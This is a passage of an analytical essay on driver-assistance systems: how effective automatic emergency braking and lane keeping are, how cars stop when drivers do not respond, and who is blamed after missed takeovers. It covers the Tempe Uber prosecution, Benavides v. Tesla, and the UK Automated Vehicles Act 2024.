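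Newer data suggest that this side effect has disappeared. NHTSA's *PARTS*, its page on the partnership, reports that a check using cars' actual mileage found 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, compared with 48% by the usual method. If the two estimates differ only in method, cars with automatic braking were hit from behind about 4% less often than other cars, since 0.50/0.52 is 0.96. The brakes may still misfire, but misfires cannot be causing anything close to a 20% increase in these crashes.

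Speed is a more serious limit. AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), from the American motoring organisation, describes track tests of four cars that had avoided a dummy car at lower speeds. Three also avoided it at 45 mph (72 km/h), but none of those three did at 55 mph (89 km/h). Stopping from 55 mph takes about 1.5 times the distance needed from 45 mph, so the software has to recognise the obstacle from much farther away, when its evidence is weaker. US carmakers asked for more time to meet stricter automatic braking criteria in the government's safety ratings, and the criteria now apply from the 2027 model year, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

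In the crash data, automatic braking was less effective in the dark, on bends, on wet roads, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry. PARTS found it less effective on roads with low speed limits, which seems to contradict AAA's tests. However, posted limits are a poor guide to speed when a crash happens, and many crashes on fast roads may happen in slow queues, where automatic braking works well.

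PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for conditions where cars with automatic braking made up an unusually large share of the cars that hit the vehicle ahead. It identified older drivers, bends and wintry roads. Automatic braking may work less well in these conditions, but the study did not measure its effectiveness directly.

Protection for pedestrians is much weaker. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that cars with pedestrian braking had 8.5% fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few of these to rule out no effect. Avoiding pedestrians is evidently much harder on real roads than in Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, where the car had perfect sensors and avoided the pedestrian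 in 17 of 20 runs.

The limits of automatic braking only partly justify relying on the driver, because a camera that cannot make out a pedestrian in the dark cannot trigger an alert either. An alert helps when the software has some evidence of a hazard but not enough to justify full braking, as often happens at high speed. The alert can then sound before the car could safely brake on its own.

### Stopping when nobody responds

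A car uses automatic emergency braking for an obstacle and a minimal-risk manoeuvre when the driver does not respond. UN rules already require some form of this manoeuvre for Level 2 and Level 3 cars.

Automatic stops benefit drivers whom average takeover times leave out, such as one who is unconscious. A louder alert may do nothing for them, and if the car doesn't stop, it keeps going until it meets something it can't handle. None of the large crash studies measures how often these stops prevent a crash, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

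A car that stops itself may end up stationary in a live lane. The two fatal crashes into stationary Teslas show the danger. Their link to driver assistance came to light on 31 August 2026. The first happened on Interstate 4 in Florida at about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025. Popa reports that a lorry clipped a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped in the centre lane and pushed it into another lorry, killing the Tesla's 43-year-old driver. State troopers could not explain why the car had stopped (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*).

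The second happened just after 3 am on 31 October 2025, when a pickup truck ran into the back of another 2020 Model 3 on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The report lists the car's speed as 0 mph, the weather as clear and the driver assistance status as "Verified Engaged".

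Tesla redacted the account of what happened, the software version and the area where the system was meant to operate, calling them confidential business information, so the reasons for the stops are unknown. The cars may have been responding to inattentive drivers, the software may have braked for something that was not there, or the drivers may have stopped the cars themselves. The last is possible because carmakers have to report a crash if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of it, and a driver braking at a moderate 4 metres per second squared can stop from 70 mph in about eight seconds.

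The crashes show why it matters where a car stops, but they are not evidence that minimal-risk manoeuvres fail. A driver approaching at 70 mph (113 km/h) who needs 2.25 seconds to respond must see a stationary car from about 131 metres away to stop in time. If the car ahead is still moving at 30 km/h, the driver needs only 85 metres to slow to its speed. A car whose sensors still work should therefore drive slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit if it can.

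### Keeping a person involved

Other designs try to keep the driver attentive before a hazard appears. The simplest asks the driver to check the road at regular intervals, whether or not she seems distracted, but a request may come too late to help. If a stationary car comes into view 12 seconds ahead, as one did before the BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, a driver who looks up only when asked needs about 2.25 seconds to respond. At 120 km/h, she must also start braking while the stationary car is still 2.1 seconds away, so a request can help only if it comes in the first 7.7 seconds or so.

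With one request a minute, the chance that one falls in that period is about 13%. A request every ten seconds raises the chance to about 77%, but few drivers would tolerate 360 requests an hour. Regular requests may still keep people more alert between looks. In Mishler and Chen's experiment, drivers who answered occasional general-knowledge questions detected more hazards, but drivers who answered questions about the road did not.

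In shared control, the driver keeps steering while the car helps, so no handover is needed. Lane keeping assistance, a common form, nudges the steering when the car is about to leave its lane, and the driver can override it. PARTS found that cars with this feature had 5.3% fewer crashes in which the car left the road, and 9.2% fewer such crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. For cars that also had lane centring, which steers continuously, the reductions were 4.4% and 10.6%, so the extra automation brought no clear gain.

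These benefits are modest, perhaps partly because some drivers turn lane keeping off. The driver also gets no rest, which is much of what buyers of partial automation pay for. But the division of labour is sensible. The software watches for rare events, a task people do badly for long periods, and the driver does the active work that keeps her involved. Automatic emergency braking divides the job the same way when somebody drives by hand.

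Test vehicles can carry a second operator, as Uber's did until a few months before the Tempe crash. If each operator missed one failure in ten, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in 100. But some hazards are hard for anyone to see. If half of each operator's misses were hazards the other would also miss, both would miss about one in 20. A second operator also has to speak up, and the driver has to understand and react, so a second operator helps little when a hazard is a second away. They are more useful for noticing that the driver has picked up a phone. A company can pay a second salary for every car during testing, but an ordinary owner can't.

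### Cars that never need a prompt response

The remaining option is to build a car that handles every urgent situation itself. Waymo's driverless taxis are the main example with a substantial record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

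This is strong evidence that a car can be safe without a driver who responds to alerts. The result cannot be compared directly with the 49% for automatic braking, which covers only crashes into the vehicle ahead. The human drivers in the study also include people who were drunk, drowsy or distracted, so it does not show how Waymo's cars compare with an alert driver whose car has automatic braking. IIHS adds that the result is limited in scale and that the federal system for collecting crash data on automated vehicles needs to improve.

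Private cars can rely less on driver alerts if they drive themselves only where they can stop for obstacles without the driver's help. A Level 3 car already has to be able to do this at any speed it is allowed to drive. If its sensors are limited, its maximum speed has to be low, so drivers can seldom use the feature, as Mercedes found with Drive Pilot.

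## Who is held responsible when the person does not react in time?

A driver who misses an alert may be held responsible for the crash that follows, even if the alert came too late to help. When a system switches off a second before impact, as in the Chinese crashes mentioned earlier, the manufacturer can say that the driver was in control when the car crashed. The 30-second window in the US crash reporting rules partly guards against this.

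### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator can be blamed for a failure they had little control over. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

Elish's clearest example of how this happens comes from aviation. Autopilots took over more of the flying, but US rules still made the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the pilot fails to respond in that time, only the pilot can be at fault, because the autopilot has met its standard. The same logic could apply to any car that issues its takeover request on time.

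In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misunderstood what was happening, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators named poor system feedback and training among the causes, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

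Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. Its operators had no way of knowing, and by the time the story became public, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when a crash attracts heavy publicity before anyone has investigated it. That happened in Tempe, where the police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

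Elish writes about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability, so courts may treat operators differently. She does think that these perceptions can influence official inquiries.

### The case for holding drivers responsible

Someone who switches on a Level 2 system takes on a known duty to watch the road, and other road users depend on them to do so. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since a machine cannot answer to society. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

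Many failures to supervise are also plain misuse. Uber, for example, found some of its operators using their phones, which automation did not force them to do.

Holding people responsible may also keep them attentive, though the evidence is thin. In the month-long Tesla study, escalations became rarer, perhaps because drivers wanted to avoid a lockout. But a penalty can only influence what people decide to do. It would probably have done little for the wartime radar observers, who were already trying to concentrate, or for the Gothenburg drivers who hit an obstacle they were watching. It is fair to blame drivers for choosing to look away, but less fair to blame them for lapses that the manufacturer could have predicted and designed for.

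### The Tempe prosecution

Prosecutors charged Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, more than a year after deciding not to charge the company. The local prosecutors, in Maricopa County, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons in her one-page letter (Polk, 2019). She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because the video probably did not show the scene accurately.

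In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. The county attorney said that anyone who gets behind the wheel has a responsibility to control the vehicle safely, according to KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian*.

Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, challenged that standard in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. Negligent homicide required a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The lawyers argued that prosecutors let the grand jury compare her with someone driving an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with another person monitoring an automated one. The research on vigilance supports them, because even a conscientious supervisor will miss more than a driver who is steering. The lower standard might still not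 have cleared Vasquez, given how long she spent looking down.

The defence also disputed what she was looking at. In *Demand For Dismissal*, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that her personal phone was on the passenger seat, streaming a television show that she was only listening to, as Uber allowed. They said the phone near her knee was a work phone that Uber required her to monitor for messages. If so, Uber had given her a reason to look away from the road. But Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel, and Vasquez had told investigators that she was looking at the car's tablet.

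In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, so no trial settled the dispute. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

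*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The alert came too late for anyone to use, but the case against her did not depend on it, because the NTSB had found that an attentive operator could have stopped without an alert.

The outcome partly fits Elish's argument. Vasquez neglected her duty, but she was the only one to face criminal charges, even though the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family ten days after the crash, according to the defence motion. Because the case ended in a plea, it left open how much attention the law can expect from a supervisor.

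### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

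Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, as Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the name "Autopilot" itself showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award:

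| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla | $200 million |

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She found that the trial evidence was more than enough to support it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026. Its supporters had filed briefs the month before that attack different parts of the verdict:

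- Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects to a legal duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry.
- Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the amounts above, that would be about $128 million.

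The foundation confuses how much Tesla contributed to the crash with how badly it behaved. A company with a third of the responsibility may still deserve punishment. The Chamber is right that carmakers need to know what the law requires of them, but industry practice is a poor guide, as IIHS's low ratings of Level 2 safeguards suggest. If carmakers only had to match one another, none of them would have a legal reason to do better.

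The verdict placed most of the blame on McGee, though Tesla had wanted him to bear all of it. If the verdict survives, manufacturers will not be able to assume that a driver's obvious negligence protects them.

### The Texas driver who blamed the software

Drivers can also try to shift blame to the automation. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The system was actually Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.

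NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, states that, according to the car's data, the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph limit when it went straight through a junction where it had to turn right.

The pedal data are strong evidence that the software did not choose that speed, and Fortune (2026) reports them as a sign that the software was not to blame. The Next Web goes too far in saying that the NTSB found the driver had caused the crash, because the NTSB's findings are preliminary and do not yet include a probable cause. The pedal data also cannot show whether the driver was conscious. If he was, he made a choice that no alert could be expected to correct. If he had collapsed onto the pedal, investigators would need to ask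 whether the car could have detected this and whether it should have ignored the pedal.

Notebookcheck's *Tesla driver fully pressed accelerator before crash, according to preliminary findings* reports that the driver faces a manslaughter charge, and TTNews reports that Tesla is being sued. The NTSB's eventual finding will not decide either case. The agency investigates to prevent accidents rather than to assign legal blame, and federal law bars its reports from civil claims for damages, as Kratter and Morrison point out.

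### Responsibility after a transition demand in Britain

In all three cases, people argued about responsibility after somebody had died. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is meant to settle responsibility in advance by linking it to the takeover request, or "transition demand".

The rules apply only to cars that the government has authorised as safe to drive themselves without anyone monitoring them. When such a feature is on, the person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Level 2 drivers get no protection, because they have to monitor the car. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), sets out when a user-in-charge can face prosecution for the way the car drives:

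| Situation | Is the person immune? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has made no demand | Yes |
| The car has made a demand, but the transition period has not ended | Yes, until they take control |
| They have taken control | Only for the results of something the car did earlier, and only if their own driving was careful and competent |
| The transition period has ended and they have not taken control | No |
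| The period has ended, and the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with the missed takeover | Yes |

The person remains immune until the transition period ends, even after the alert sounds. The government must require the period to be long enough for a person to prepare and take control, and require the car to keep driving safely until then. The car must also give another alert when the period ends.

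The immunity covers only the manner of driving. A person can still face prosecution for being drunk or unlicensed, or for deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it should not. The user-in-charge must stay awake but may look away from the road and watch the car's built-in screen, according to the transport department's consultation paper, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. Using a handheld phone remains illegal.

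The Act gives drivers a slightly odd incentive to delay taking over. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds immediately becomes responsible as an ordinary driver, while someone who waits stays immune until the handover period ends. Courts could reduce this problem by considering how recently the person took over when judging their first few seconds of driving.

None of this protects anyone yet. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government cannot authorise a car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and a consultation on the draft ran until September 2026.

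A related rule takes effect sooner, on 7 January 2027. It bars companies from using terms such as "self-driving" to market cars to UK consumers if a driver must still monitor them. This appears to rule out the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for a Level 2 system. "Autopilot" is not on the list of restricted terms, but a separate offence covers marketing likely to mislead people into thinking a car can safely drive itself.

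### How much notice is fair?

The Act does not specify the length of the transition period. The consultation paper asks whether Britain should set a minimum, such as the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, and whether it should vary with the situation or the user.

Ten seconds would let nearly all the drivers in Körber's experiment make a first input, but a first input is not steady driving. Adding the eight seconds or so that steering took to settle in another experiment gives a rough idea of how long a person needs:

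| Driver | First input | Steering settled |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 3 s | 11 s |
| Slowest one in 20 | 6 s | 14 s |

By this estimate, only about 15% of drivers would be steering steadily ten seconds after the demand to take over. Ten seconds is therefore a defensible minimum for taking the wheel, but it is too short for a court to expect drivers to be driving normally as soon as it ends.

The car should give much more notice of planned limits. A sudden obstacle should not shorten the notice period. If the car cannot give the driver enough time, the manufacturer should stay responsible for dealing with the obstacle.

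The driver must also be able to perceive the demand. The government must have particular regard to disabled users when it sets its requirements, which is a good reason to require a vibration for drivers who cannot hear a chime.

Whether the driver is held responsible may depend as much on proof as on time. A driver who claims immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge, and that either the car had not made a valid demand or the transition period had not ended. Most of the evidence will be in the car's own data. A British driver whose car lost that data, as the Ford in San Antonio lost its record of any collision warning, could struggle to prove that the car had made no demand. A driver who claims that the car mishandled a missed takeover need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

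The same burden should apply to the demand. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, recommended that cars record when they issue a demand, according to the consultation paper. If that record is missing, the law should presume that the driver got no notice, since the manufacturer designed the recorder and the driver had no way to check it.
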